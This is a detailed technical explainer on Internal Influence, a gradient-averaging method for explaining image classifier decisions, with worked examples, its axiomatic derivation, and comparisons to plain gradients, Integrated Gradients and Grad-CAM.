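# Internal Influence: explaining an image classifier's decision through its input pixels

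## What does it mean to explain an image classifier's decision by its pixels?

Internal Influence is a method for explaining the output of a neural network, usually one that sorts images into classes. It scores each part of the network, or each pixel of the image, by how strongly a chosen output responds to it, averaged over a chosen set of inputs. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the measure, and Captum, a software library for the PyTorch machine-learning framework, includes a version of it. The method belongs to a large family of methods that usually produce a highlight map, a picture laid over or beside the original in which the highest-scoring pixels stand out. Reading such a map correctly requires knowing roughly how a classifier gets from pixels to an answer.

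### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to one number per class. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes a standard example, VGG16, which Leino and colleagues use in most of their experiments. VGG16 takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers. It outputs 1,000 numbers, called class scores or logits, one for each class in the ImageNet challenge, a competition built on a large collection of labelled photographs. The scores have no fixed scale, but the class with the highest score is the classifier's answer.

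A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

P(c) = exp(S_c) / [exp(S_1) + exp(S_2) + … + exp(S_n)]

The probability of one class therefore depends on the scores of all the others. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives "sports car" a score of 5, "convertible" 4 and "minivan" 0. The softmax converts these scores to a probability of 73% for "sports car". If changing a few pixels lowers the "convertible" score to 2 and leaves the other two unchanged, the probability of "sports car" rises to 95%.

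If we explain a class's probability rather than its score, a pixel can look important for that class merely because it counts against a rival. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the class score when they generated artificial images typical of a class. When they maximised the probability instead, the images were less distinct. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, also take the score before the softmax as the output to explain.

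### Units, feature maps and receptive fields

VGG16 has 16 layers with learned weights, 13 convolutional and three fully connected. A unit, or neuron, is one number that the network computes, and its value for a given image is its activation. In a convolutional layer, a small filter, three by three in VGG16, slides across the output of the layer below and computes a weighted sum at every position. The resulting grid of units is a feature map. Units in the same feature map share the same weights, so they respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. In a fully connected layer, every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below.

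The network applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit) after every weighted sum except the one that yields the class scores. A ReLU is the function max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A stack of weighted sums with nothing between them would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and explaining the classifier would then amount to listing its weights. The network also halves the height and width of its feature maps at five points by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. The layer conv4_1, on which Leino and colleagues based several of their examples, comes after three of these reductions and has 512 feature maps of 28 by 28 units.

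A unit in a convolutional layer depends on only part of the image. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, define the receptive field as the size of the input region that produces a given unit, and derive a formula for its width:

r = 1 + the sum, over layers, of (filter width − 1) × (the product of the step sizes of all earlier layers)

For conv4_1 in VGG16, the formula gives a width of 60 pixels, and a square of that width covers about 7% of the image. In a photograph that a car fills, a unit at this layer can depend on a wheel or part of the roof but not on the whole car. By the end of the convolutional layers, the width has grown to 212 pixels, nearly the full width of the image.

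These figures are upper limits. Pixels near the centre of the square affect the unit more than pixels at the edge, because they reach it by more routes through the network. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the effective receptive field has a Gaussian shape and takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one. A crop of the full square will therefore overstate the area that affects the unit.

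### Gradients and the plain gradient map

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one pixel or unit changes slightly and the others in its layer stay fixed. Imagine an image of two pixels, left and right, with brightness L and R between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a classifier whose score for some class is

S = 2 + 3L + R

Brightening the left pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, while brightening the right pixel by the same amount raises it by 0.1. The gradient is therefore 3 for the left pixel and 1 for the right. These gradients are the same for every image because they are the weights of a linear model. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman start from this linear case, where the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance.

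In a deep network, the gradients differ from image to image. Simonyan and colleagues therefore replace the network, close to a given image, with its best linear approximation and read the weights of that. The approximation is S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the list of gradients at that image. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes w by working backwards from the class score and multiplying the rates of change at each layer. At a ReLU, it lets the gradient through if the unit's value was positive and sets it to zero if the value was negative. In an example from Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a gradient of 0.4 arriving at a unit with value 1 passes unchanged, while a gradient of −0.5 arriving at a unit with value −1 becomes zero.

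Much of the appeal of gradients is their speed. The main alternative is to cover or alter parts of the image and measure how the output changes. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that doing this feature by feature takes at least as many runs of the model as there are features, whereas gradients need only one or a few forward and backward passes. For VGG16, that means a few passes instead of at least 150,528 runs.

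Simonyan and colleagues took the class with the highest score and computed the gradient of that score with respect to every colour value of every pixel. They then took the absolute values of these gradients and kept the largest of the three at each pixel. The result is the simplest highlight map, which this report calls the plain gradient map. A bright point marks a pixel where a small change of colour would change the score a lot. The map does not show whether the score would go up or down.

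Simonyan and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be used to locate objects. They treated the 5% of pixels with the highest scores as samples of the object and the 30% with the lowest as samples of the background, used a colour-based segmentation program to assign the rest, and entered the resulting boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose system had learned from marked object positions. Their result is respectable for a network that had seen only image labels, and it means that the maps contain information about where objects are. It is weaker evidence about what the network relied on, because a classifier that recognised boats by the water around them would do badly in this contest even if its maps were perfectly accurate.

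The maps are often hard to read, too. The *Saliency Maps* chapter applies the plain gradient to VGG16 on three photographs. For one that the network labelled "greyhound", the map highlights the dog but also some patches around a book beside it. According to the chapter, the method seems to fail on the other two, a bowl of ramen and an octopus that the network labelled as an eel. No one knows what the correct map would be for these photographs, so the patches around the book could be noise, or the network could really be using those pixels.

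### Sensitivity, credit and training data

People want to learn from a highlight map why the classifier gave its answer. The methods compute narrower results, which are easy to confuse with one another.

Leino and colleagues distinguish influence, which is how sensitive the output is to a pixel or unit, from attribution, which is how much of the output is credited to it. (Usage is loose, and "attribution method" is also the common name for the whole family, including gradient maps.) The two-pixel classifier shows the difference. An image with L = 0.1 and R = 0.9 scores 3.2, and the score is three times as sensitive to the left pixel as to the right. A completely black image scores 2, and of the 1.2 increase from there, the left pixel contributes 0.3 and the right pixel 0.9. So the left pixel has more influence, but the right pixel gets more credit.

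As Sarpong and Commey state, every method that divides a prediction among features needs a reference of this kind, whether or not the user realizes they have chosen one. If the reference had been a white image, which scores 6, the left pixel would have accounted for 2.7 of the 2.8 drop in score.

A ReLU in the network can widen the gap further. For example, the score 1 − max(0, 1 − L − R) uses one ReLU and equals L + R, capped at 1. When both pixels are white, a slight change to either leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero and the plain gradient map is blank. Yet turning both pixels black would lower the score from 1 to 0, so a zero gradient does not prove that a pixel played no part in the score. The *Saliency Maps* chapter describes this as the saturation problem of plain gradients.

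Sarpong and Commey caution that most attribution methods, including all the gradient-based ones, yield a causal effect only under assumptions about how the data came about, and that authors rarely state these assumptions. A gradient describes how the score changes if someone edits one pixel in an image file, but not how it would change if the photographed car had a soft top, which would alter thousands of pixels at once, including those in shadows and reflections.

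A different question again is which training images shaped the network in the first place. This is the subject of "influence functions", which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted from statistics, and the similar name invites confusion. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test image (a measure of how wrong the model is) would change if one training example counted slightly more during training:

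influence of z on the test loss = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, not the pixels, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The method ranks training examples. In one experiment, Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that had learned to tell dogs from fish on 900 images of each. Both correctly labelled the same photograph of a fish. For the simpler classifier, a support vector machine, the helpful training images were mostly fish that resembled the photograph pixel by pixel. For the neural network, some of the most helpful training images were dogs, a difference that a map highlighting the photograph's pixels could not have shown.

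The mathematics behind influence functions assumes that the training loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, which is not true of deep networks. Koh and Liang nevertheless found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss on a small convolutional network. Zhang and colleagues still list the convexity assumption and the computation needed to handle H among the method's difficulties, and many later methods try to ease them. Internal Influence avoids both difficulties because it keeps the weights fixed, even when it averages over training images, and does not estimate how different training would have changed them.

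### The gap that Leino and colleagues set out to fill

By 2018 researchers had two ways of making pictures from a classifier, each with a strength the other lacked. Pixel maps connected a prediction to the image that produced it, but only for one image at a time. A map for one photograph of a sports car is of little use for the next photograph, where the roof falls on different pixels.

The other line of work tried to picture what a network had learned. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced a technique for visualising the function of intermediate layers, and others searched for, or synthesised, images that maximally activate a chosen unit. These pictures show what a unit responds to across images. A unit that responds to wheels, for example, does so in any photograph with a wheel in it. But the pictures don't show whether the wheel unit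 contributes to the answer "sports car", because a unit can have an activation of 10 and still contribute nothing to a class if the weights that lead from it towards that class are zero.

Leino and colleagues proposed taking the gradient of the output with respect to units inside the network, averaging it over a set of images, and then visualizing only the most influential units. In their opening example, they examined why VGG16 answers "sports car" rather than "convertible". They measured how much each feature map at conv4_1 influenced the difference between the network's outputs for the two classes. They then rendered the receptive field of the most influential feature map in several photographs of sports cars, and in most of them it fell on the top of the car. The same feature map could be used for all the photographs, which is not possible with a pixel map, and it was ranked by its effect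 on the output, not by its activation. Still, the example is only a few pictures, and it is persuasive mainly because a person would also look at the roof to tell the two kinds of car apart.

Leino and colleagues called their measure distributional influence because it averages over a distribution of inputs. In Captum's code, the name Internal Influence refers to one special case, in which those inputs lie on a path from a baseline image to the image being explained. The baseline is all zeros unless the user picks another.

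## What does Internal Influence measure?

To compute Internal Influence, a user chooses which part of the network to score, which output to explain and which inputs to average the gradients over. Leino and colleagues included all three choices in their definition, so the same formula can score the pixels of one photograph or the hidden units that matter for a whole class.

### The slice, the quantity and the distribution of interest

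A classifier computes its output layer by layer, and a slice cuts this computation in two at a chosen layer:

f(x) = g(h(x))

The function h turns the image x into the values z of the units at that layer, and g turns those values into the output. If we cut VGG16 at conv4_1, h maps the image's 150,528 colour values to the values of 401,408 units. To score pixels instead, we let h return the image unchanged, so g is the entire network.

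The output f has to be a single number, called the quantity of interest. It can be the score of one class or the difference between the scores of two, and the choice can change which unit has more influence. Suppose that increasing a wheel unit by 1 raises the scores for "sports car" and "convertible" by 2 each, while increasing a roof unit by 1 raises "sports car" by 1.5 and lowers "convertible" by 1. For the "sports car" score alone, the wheel unit has more influence, 2 against 1.5. For the difference between the two scores, the wheel unit has an influence of 0 and the roof unit 2.5. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applied the same approach to a language model that fills gaps in sentences, using the difference between the scores of "is" and "are" to find out why the model preferred "is".

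The distribution of interest, P, gives the weight of each input in the average. It can put all the weight on one image, or spread it evenly over the photographs of cats in a dataset, over the whole dataset, or over the images on a straight line from a baseline to the image being explained.

With these choices made, the influence of unit j is

influence of j = ∫ [∂g/∂z_j at z = h(x)] P(x) dx

The expression in square brackets is the gradient of the output with respect to unit j for one image, and the integral averages it over P. For n images of equal weight, this is an ordinary mean:

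influence of j = (1/n) × [gradient for image 1 + gradient for image 2 + … + gradient for image n]

To compute Internal Influence, a program runs the first image through the network and stores the value of every unit. It then backpropagates from the quantity of interest to the chosen layer, which gives the gradients for all the units in that layer in a single pass. The program repeats both passes for each of the other images and averages each unit's gradients. When the images form a line, there are infinitely many of them, so the program uses an evenly spaced sample.

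Because this average keeps the gradients' signs, positive and negative gradients can cancel. If a unit has a gradient of +1 for half of the images and −1 for the other half, its influence over the whole set is 0, although the output responds to it in every image. An influence near zero over a class can therefore mean that the unit has no effect on the output or that its effect has opposite signs in different images. Averaging the two groups of images separately would distinguish these cases.

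### A worked example

In a simple example, an image has two pixels with brightness x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, a unit computes y = x₁ + x₂, and the score is min(y, 1). This is the capped score from the discussion of plain gradients, now with a slice that splits it into h, which adds the two pixels, and g, which applies the cap. The gradient of the score with respect to y is 1 when y is below 1 and 0 when y is above 1. It is undefined at y = 1 because the slope is different on the two sides.

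For the white image (1, 1), y is 2, which is above the cap. If P contains only this image, the influence of y is 0.

Now let P be the path from black to white. The image at a fraction α of the way is (α, α), and it gives y = 2α. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the influence is 0.5. The gradient is undefined at the halfway point, but a single point doesn't affect the integral. A program that sampled ten images at α = 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95 would compute a gradient of 1 for five and 0 for the other five, which also average to 0.5.

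Finally, let P consist of two images with equal weight, (1, 1) and (0.2, 0.3). The gradient is 0 for the white image. The darker image has y = 0.5, which is below the cap, so its gradient is 1. The mean gradient is again 0.5.

The two results of 0.5 have different meanings. Along the path, the score responds to y during half of the brightening from black to white. For the pair of images, the score still responds to y at one of the two. Interpreting either result requires knowing P.

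### Saturation

The gradient of 0 for the white image is an example of the saturation problem with plain gradients. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network of the same kind to show that covering up pixels one at a time does not solve it. If we blacken only one pixel of the white image, y falls from 2 to 1 and the score stays at 1.

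Shrikumar and colleagues also object that gradients can change abruptly. In the example, images with y = 0.99 and y = 1.01 look alike and score 0.99 and 1, but their gradients are 1 and 0. Averaging the gradient along the path smooths out this jump. When y is above 1, the gradient is 1 along a fraction 1/y of the path and 0 along the rest, so the influence for y = 1.01 is 0.99, just below the influence of 1 for y = 0.99.

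Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) found in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* that saturation is also common in a real classifier, a GoogLeNet network trained on ImageNet. They scaled the brightness of each of 30 random ImageNet images from zero to its actual value. The probability of the top class levelled off for every image, and for most it did so at about a fifth of full brightness.

Some of this flattening comes from the softmax. The gradient of a probability p with respect to its own class score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 99%. This applies to Leino and colleagues, who used softmax outputs as their quantities of interest. But Sundararajan and colleagues found that class scores before the softmax and activations of intermediate layers also level off. They suggest that the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink once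 the network has learned those features well, but they did not test this by following a network through training.

One of their photographs shows a reflex camera, which the network labelled correctly with a probability of 0.994. Most of the pixels with the largest gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out parts of these areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.997, and they concluded that the areas were irrelevant and the gradients misleading. They may be right, but the test is not conclusive, because blackening one of the two pixels in the white image doesn't change the score, even though both contribute to it. The size of the gradients is more informative. At full brightness, the gradients for the camera photograph were close to zero, so the map exaggerated tiny differences. At low brightness they were much larger, and the most important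 pixels lay on the camera.

The main argument for averaging along the path is that the average includes those larger gradients. The drawback is that many images on the path are very dark copies of the photograph, and the network may have seen few such images in training. Leino and colleagues have reservations about Integrated Gradients, the best-known method that uses a path, because they consider a network's behaviour unpredictable on inputs unlike its training data. Their own formula has the same drawback when P is a path.

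Averaging over real photographs avoids the dark copies but does not always overcome saturation. If the two images in the example had been (1, 1) and (0.8, 0.9), both gradients would have been 0, and so would the influence. The same could happen with a class of photographs if the network is confident about all of them.

### Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients as special cases

Several established methods are special cases of Internal Influence, each with a particular choice of slice and distribution. If we score pixels and let P contain only one image, the formula gives the gradient at that image, which is the basis of the plain gradient map. If P consists of copies of the image with random (Gaussian) noise added, we get SmoothGrad, as Lu and colleagues note.

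Integrated Gradients needs one more step. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of pixel i in an image x, compared with a baseline x′, as

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The integral is the average gradient along the path, which is the path version of Internal Influence with pixels as the parts to score. Integrated Gradients multiplies this average by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value. Lu and colleagues leave out this factor when they describe Integrated Gradients as a special case of the 2018 formula. Leino and colleagues more carefully call the path version "similar" to Integrated Gradients.

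For the white image and a black baseline, each pixel has an average gradient of 0.5 and differs from the baseline by 1, so Integrated Gradients gives each an attribution of 0.5. Multiplying by the difference from the baseline doesn't change the result here, but it does for the image (0.9, 0.6). There, y reaches 1.5 and the gradient is 1 over the first two thirds of the path, so both pixels have an influence of 2/3. Their attributions are 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 and 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, which add up to the score of 1 (a property called completeness). The brighter pixel gets a larger attribution even though the score responds equally to both.

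Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, some of whom had developed Integrated Gradients, carried the path over to hidden units. Like Captum, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, use the name Internal Influence only for the version with a path:

influence of y = ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂y for the image x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

The images in this formula lie on a straight line, but the unit values they produce generally do not, because the ReLUs in the layers below switch on and off at different points along that line.

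| Parts scored | Averaged over | Further step | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | One image | Largest absolute value of the three colours | Plain gradient map |
| Pixels | Noisy copies of one image | None | SmoothGrad |
| Pixels | Path from baseline to image | Multiply by the pixel's difference from the baseline | Integrated Gradients |
| Units | Path from baseline to image | None | Path version of Internal Influence |
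| Units | Images of one class | None | Influence for a class, as in Leino and colleagues |

All of these methods need gradients to exist at almost every input they average over. Leino and colleagues assume that the quantity of interest is differentiable, which is not strictly true of a network with ReLUs. This is harmless in the worked example because only one image on the path falls on the kink. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives a harmful case, the function max(x₁, x₂) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The two pixels are equal along the whole path, so the gradient does not exist at any point on it.

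A program will still return an answer, but the answer can depend on how the programmer wrote the function. If the program treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as zero, writing the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives x₂ all of the influence, while writing it as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives x₁ all of the influence. Exact ties are probably uncommon in photographs, though a block of identical pixels can produce them where a network keeps the largest of several values.

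### The axioms and the proof for pixels

There are many ways to summarise how an output depends on a pixel, and Leino and colleagues wanted a reason to prefer the average gradient. They took their approach from cooperative game theory, which studies, among other things, how to measure the power of each member of a group. The approach is to list properties that a good measure should have, called axioms, and then prove that only one measure has them all. They use three axioms for pixels.

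The axiom of linear agreement requires that if a model's output is a weighted sum of the pixels, the influence of each pixel is its weight. For the score 3L + R, the left pixel must have an influence of 3 and the right pixel an influence of 1, no matter which images are in P.

Distributional marginality requires a pixel to have the same influence in two models if the gradient with respect to that pixel is the same in both for all the inputs that P can produce. Consider the capped score min(x₁ + x₂, 1) and the uncapped score x₁ + x₂. At the image (0.2, 0.3), both have a gradient of 1 for each pixel. If P produces only that image, the axiom requires equal influences, even though the models differ for brighter images. The axiom restricts measures more than the marginality principle in game theory, which requires equal influences only when the gradients match everywhere. Leino and colleagues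 present it as a weaker form of that principle, but they remark later in the paper that it implies marginality.

Under the axiom of distribution linearity, when P is a mixture of distributions, the influence under P is the average of the influences under each, weighted by their shares of the mixture. Common inputs therefore count for more than rare ones.

The proof begins with a single image, a. Let c be the gradient of the model f with respect to pixel i at this image, and let a second model be c times the brightness of pixel i. The second model is linear, so by linear agreement the influence of pixel i in it is c. Both models have the same gradient for pixel i at image a, so distributional marginality requires pixel i to have the same influence in f. The influence of a pixel for a single image must therefore be its gradient. Any other distribution is a mixture of single images, so by distribution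 linearity the pixel's influence is the corresponding average of the gradients at those images, which is the formula.

The two images in the worked example illustrate the proof. At (1, 1) the gradient for the first pixel is 0, so the linear model is 0 × x₁ and the influence is 0. At (0.2, 0.3) the linear model is 1 × x₁ and the influence is 1. Each image has a weight of one half, so the overall influence is 0.5, and any measure that satisfies the three axioms must give this result.

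The average gradient satisfies the axioms, though Leino and colleagues do not spell this out for pixels. In a linear model, the gradient with respect to a pixel is that pixel's weight everywhere, so the average is also the weight. If two models have equal gradients throughout P, their average gradients are equal too. When P is a mixture of distributions, the average gradient over P is the sum of the averages over each distribution, weighted by its share of the mixture.

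### From pixels to units

The same hidden unit can appear in many different slices, which creates a problem that doesn't arise for pixels. Leino and colleagues add two axioms to deal with it.

Slice invariance means that a unit's influence does not depend on how the rest of the network is divided up. Two slices are equivalent for a unit if the unit has the same value in both for every image and overwriting that value with any other number has the same effect on the output in both. The unit must then have the same influence in both.

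The preprocessing axiom connects units with pixels. Suppose that in all images under P, one pixel can be calculated exactly from the others, for instance because it is always a copy of its neighbour. We could feed this pixel to the network directly, or leave it out and add a unit that calculates it. Under the axiom, the unit in the second network has the same influence as the pixel in the first.

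The proof for a unit j constructs a slice whose first part outputs the whole image and the value of unit j. The second part recomputes the layer's other units from the image, uses the given value for unit j, and computes the network's output. In the worked example, the first part turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, x₂, y) and the second part computes min(y, 1).

The new slice is equivalent to the original one for unit j, so by slice invariance the unit has the same influence in both. In the new slice, we can calculate the unit's value exactly from the numbers beside it, since they are the whole image, so by preprocessing we may treat the unit as an additional pixel. The formula for pixels gives the influence of that pixel as the average gradient of the output with respect to it, which is the average of ∂g/∂z_j in the original network. Leino and colleagues also show that averaging over the images gives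 the same result as averaging over the unit values that those images produce.

The uniqueness theorem for units is stated with slice invariance and preprocessing as its conditions, but those two don't determine the formula. A measure that assigns 0 to every pixel and every unit satisfies both, and so does a measure that doubles every influence. The proof also relies on the result for pixels, which depends on the other three axioms, so the uniqueness result for units needs all five.

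### What the uniqueness proof leaves open

The proof shows that anyone who accepts the axioms has to use the average gradient. It does not show whether the axioms are the right ones for an explanation, or which layer, output and distribution to choose. In the worked example, the influence of y was 0 or 0.5 depending on the distribution P, and both values are correct by the axioms.

Distributional marginality is the most contestable of the five axioms because it rules out any measure based on large changes. The image (0.9, 0.6) has a capped score of 1. Blackening the first pixel lowers the score to 0.6, which many people would regard as evidence that the pixel mattered. But the capped model's gradient at this image is 0, the same as that of a model that gives every image a score of 1. When P is restricted to this image, the axiom requires the pixel to have the same influence in both models,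 even though the second ignores its input.

Sundararajan and colleagues start from a contrasting axiom, which they call sensitivity. If an image and its baseline differ in only one feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. The gradient at a single image violates this axiom because of saturation. Leino and colleagues accept that measures without sensitivity can have blind spots. Internal Influence satisfies it only if the user brings the baseline into P, as the path version does. Their axioms therefore permit blind spots, and the user has to choose a distribution that avoids them.

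Leino and colleagues defend distributional marginality by arguing that influence should depend only on how the model behaves on the data. Gradients only partly meet this aim. Suppose the two pixels are equal in every image under P. The models with scores 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ then agree on all of these images, but by linear agreement the influences are 2 and 0 in the first model and 1 and 1 in the second. They differ because the models respond differently when one pixel changes and the other does not, which never happens in the data. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the gradient for a single pixel also describes a change that photographs rarely contain.

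Dhamdhere and colleagues object to a consequence of linear agreement. In their example, a unit computes y = −x from a single input x, and the score is y. When x goes from 0 to 1, the score falls from 0 to −1. The unit's influence is still +1 for every possible P, because raising y raises the score. They find it highly undesirable that the only unit in its layer gets a sign opposite to that of the output, and they propose conductance, which gives −1. The influence of +1 describes how the score responds to the unit, while −1 also takes into account that this particular input pushed the unit down. A reader who wants to know what the image did to the score through this unit will find +1 misleading and needs a different measure, but the proof is still correct.

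The axioms also allow a ranking of units to depend on the units' scale. Suppose we multiply the unit in the worked example by 10 and divide by 10 in the next step, so that y = 10(x₁ + x₂) and the score is min(y/10, 1). Every image gets the same score as before, but the unit's influence along the path falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Slice invariance does not apply because the unit now has a different value. The same rescaling is possible for any unit followed by a ReLU, since multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 also multiplies its output by 10. Internal Influence can therefore rank the units differently in two networks that classify every image identically. Pixel scores don't have this problem as long as all the pixels use the same brightness scale, and multiplying the gradient by the change in the unit's value would remove it for units too.

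Integrated Gradients also has uniqueness proofs, but an error in an early claim is a reason for caution. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed in 2017 that only path methods satisfy a certain set of axioms, a result they took from economic work on dividing the cost of a project. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the claim was false as stated. In the economic setting, greater demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share, whereas a brighter pixel can lower a class score. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom that no pixel may receive negative credit if the score never falls as pixels move from their baseline values towards their values in the image. The proof for Internal Influence with pixels does not have this weakness, because it derives the formula directly instead of borrowing a theorem from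 economics.

Since then, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have shown that each of four sets of axioms singles out Integrated Gradients, in some cases only among methods of a certain type. None of the four can include linear agreement, because Integrated Gradients violates it. For the score 3L + R, with a black baseline and a left pixel of brightness 0.1, Integrated Gradients gives the left pixel 0.3, but linear agreement requires 3. Internal Influence and Integrated Gradients are therefore each uniquely determined by their own axioms, so having a uniqueness proof is not a reason to prefer one over the other.

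Attribution methods that satisfy the same axioms can still give different results. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in output to x₁, the smaller value. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages each feature's effect over all possible orders of switching the features from baseline to input, attributes half to each. Both methods satisfy the axioms in the 2017 paper, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

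## How do the scores become highlighted pixels?

Internal Influence produces a list of scores, which a program then turns into a picture. The program can draw scores for pixels directly, but scores for hidden units have no obvious place in the photograph, so they need a second calculation that links them to pixels. In both cases, the same scores can look different to a reader depending on how the program draws them.

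### The direct route

The direct method places the slice at the input, so it scores the pixels themselves. For VGG16, one backward pass from the class score gives three gradients for each pixel, one per colour channel. The program averages these gradients over the distribution of interest and draws the result.

TruLens is a software library that implements the 2018 definition. *Attribution Methods*, part of its documentation, treats this route as a special case of internal influence. The library's class for scoring pixels, InputAttribution, is an alias for its InternalInfluence class with the slice at the input. By default, TruLens also multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, which turns influence into a form of attribution. In the earlier two-pixel example, this would move the brighter highlight from the left pixel to the right one. A user who wants influence must turn off the multiplication.

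A direct map shows where the output is sensitive to the image, but it doesn't separate the reasons for that sensitivity. If the pixels of a wheel and a roof both stand out, the network may have detected a wheel and a roof separately, or one car-shaped outline that passes through both. Leino and colleagues use a second method to separate such a map into parts.

### The two-step route

In the first step, the user cuts the network at a hidden layer, computes the influence of each unit on the chosen output, and ranks the units. In the second step, the value of a top-ranked unit becomes the new quantity of interest, and the program computes the influence of every pixel on that unit:

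influence of pixel i on unit j = average of ∂z_j/∂x_i over the chosen images

The second step repeats the direct route but starts from a unit inside the network instead of a class score. It gives one map for each unit.

Suppose an image has three pixels, a, b and c, and a hidden layer has two units, z₁ = 3a + b and z₂ = 2b + c. The score is 2z₁ − z₂. The first step gives z₁ an influence of 2 and z₂ an influence of −1, so z₁ ranks first. In the second step, a, b and c have influences of 3, 1 and 0 on z₁.

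The direct route gives different numbers. In terms of pixels, the score is 2(3a + b) − (2b + c) = 6a − c, so the influences of a, b and c are 6, 0 and −1. Pixel b raises both units, and its two effects on the score cancel, so it appears in the map for z₁ but not in the direct map. Pixel c appears only in the direct map. The two-step route therefore shows which pixels affect an influential unit, but changing one of those pixels might not change the score.

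The chain rule of calculus connects the two routes. For a single image, a pixel's direct score is the sum, over all units in the layer, of the unit's influence on the output times the pixel's influence on the unit. The two-step route uses the first factor only to rank the units, then draws the second factor for a few of them. Leino and colleagues studied separately whether those few units matter much to the network's answers, by switching units off.

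### The sports car example

Leino and colleagues demonstrate the two-step method on a photograph that VGG16 labels "sports car". They cut the network at conv4_1, choose the softmax output for "sports car" as the quantity of interest, and keep the two units that most influence it. For each unit, they measure how much each pixel influences it, separately for red, green and blue, and scale the pixels of the photograph by the result. Pixels with little effect on the unit turn dark, and the rest remain visible. The two resulting pictures show a wheel and the side of the car.

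Leino and colleagues then ask why the network answered "sports car" rather than "convertible". The quantity of interest becomes the difference between the two outputs, and the layer and the drawing stay the same. As in the opening example of their paper, the receptive field of the most influential unit falls on the hard top of the car. (How much the choice of output and layer matters in general is a topic for later.)

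According to Leino and colleagues, the maps for individual units localise the features used by the network better than a plain gradient map does. Part of this advantage comes from the layer, because every unit at conv4_1 has a small receptive field and even an unimportant unit would give an equally compact map.

The match between the visible regions and parts of a car is more impressive, as is the highlight's move to the roof when the question changes. But these pictures were selected, and Leino and colleagues do not report how many photographs they tried or how often the top units fell on a recognisable part.

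Software can draw a whole feature map in the same way as a single unit. TruLens' *Visualization Methods* describes ChannelMaskVisualizer, a tool that shows the pixels with the most influence on a chosen feature map. At conv4_1 a feature map has 784 units, so the tool needs a rule for reducing them to one number. If it adds the units up, pixels anywhere in the photograph can count, and both wheels of a car may appear. The picture may show just one wheel if the tool takes the largest unit instead, because only pixels in that unit's receptive field count.

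### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM also uses gradients at a hidden layer, but it combines all the feature maps into a single picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually apply it to the last convolutional layer, where they expect the best compromise between recognisable content and spatial detail. The method first gives each feature map a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score S over the Z units of that feature map:

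weight of feature map k = (1/Z) × [∂S/∂(unit 1) + ∂S/∂(unit 2) + … + ∂S/∂(unit Z)]

For a single image, each feature map's weight is the mean Internal Influence of its units on the class score. Grad-CAM then multiplies every feature map by its weight, adds the results position by position, and sets negative sums to zero with a ReLU.

For example, two feature maps might each have two by two units. The first has 4 and 0 in its top row, 2 and 0 in its bottom row, and a weight of 0.5. The second has 0 and 1 in its top row, 3 and 0 in its bottom row, and a weight of −1. The weighted sum is 2 and −1 in the top row and −2 and 0 in the bottom row. After the ReLU, only the top left cell is still bright. In the bottom left cell, the first feature map counted for the class and the second counted more strongly against it, but the finished map shows neither contribution.

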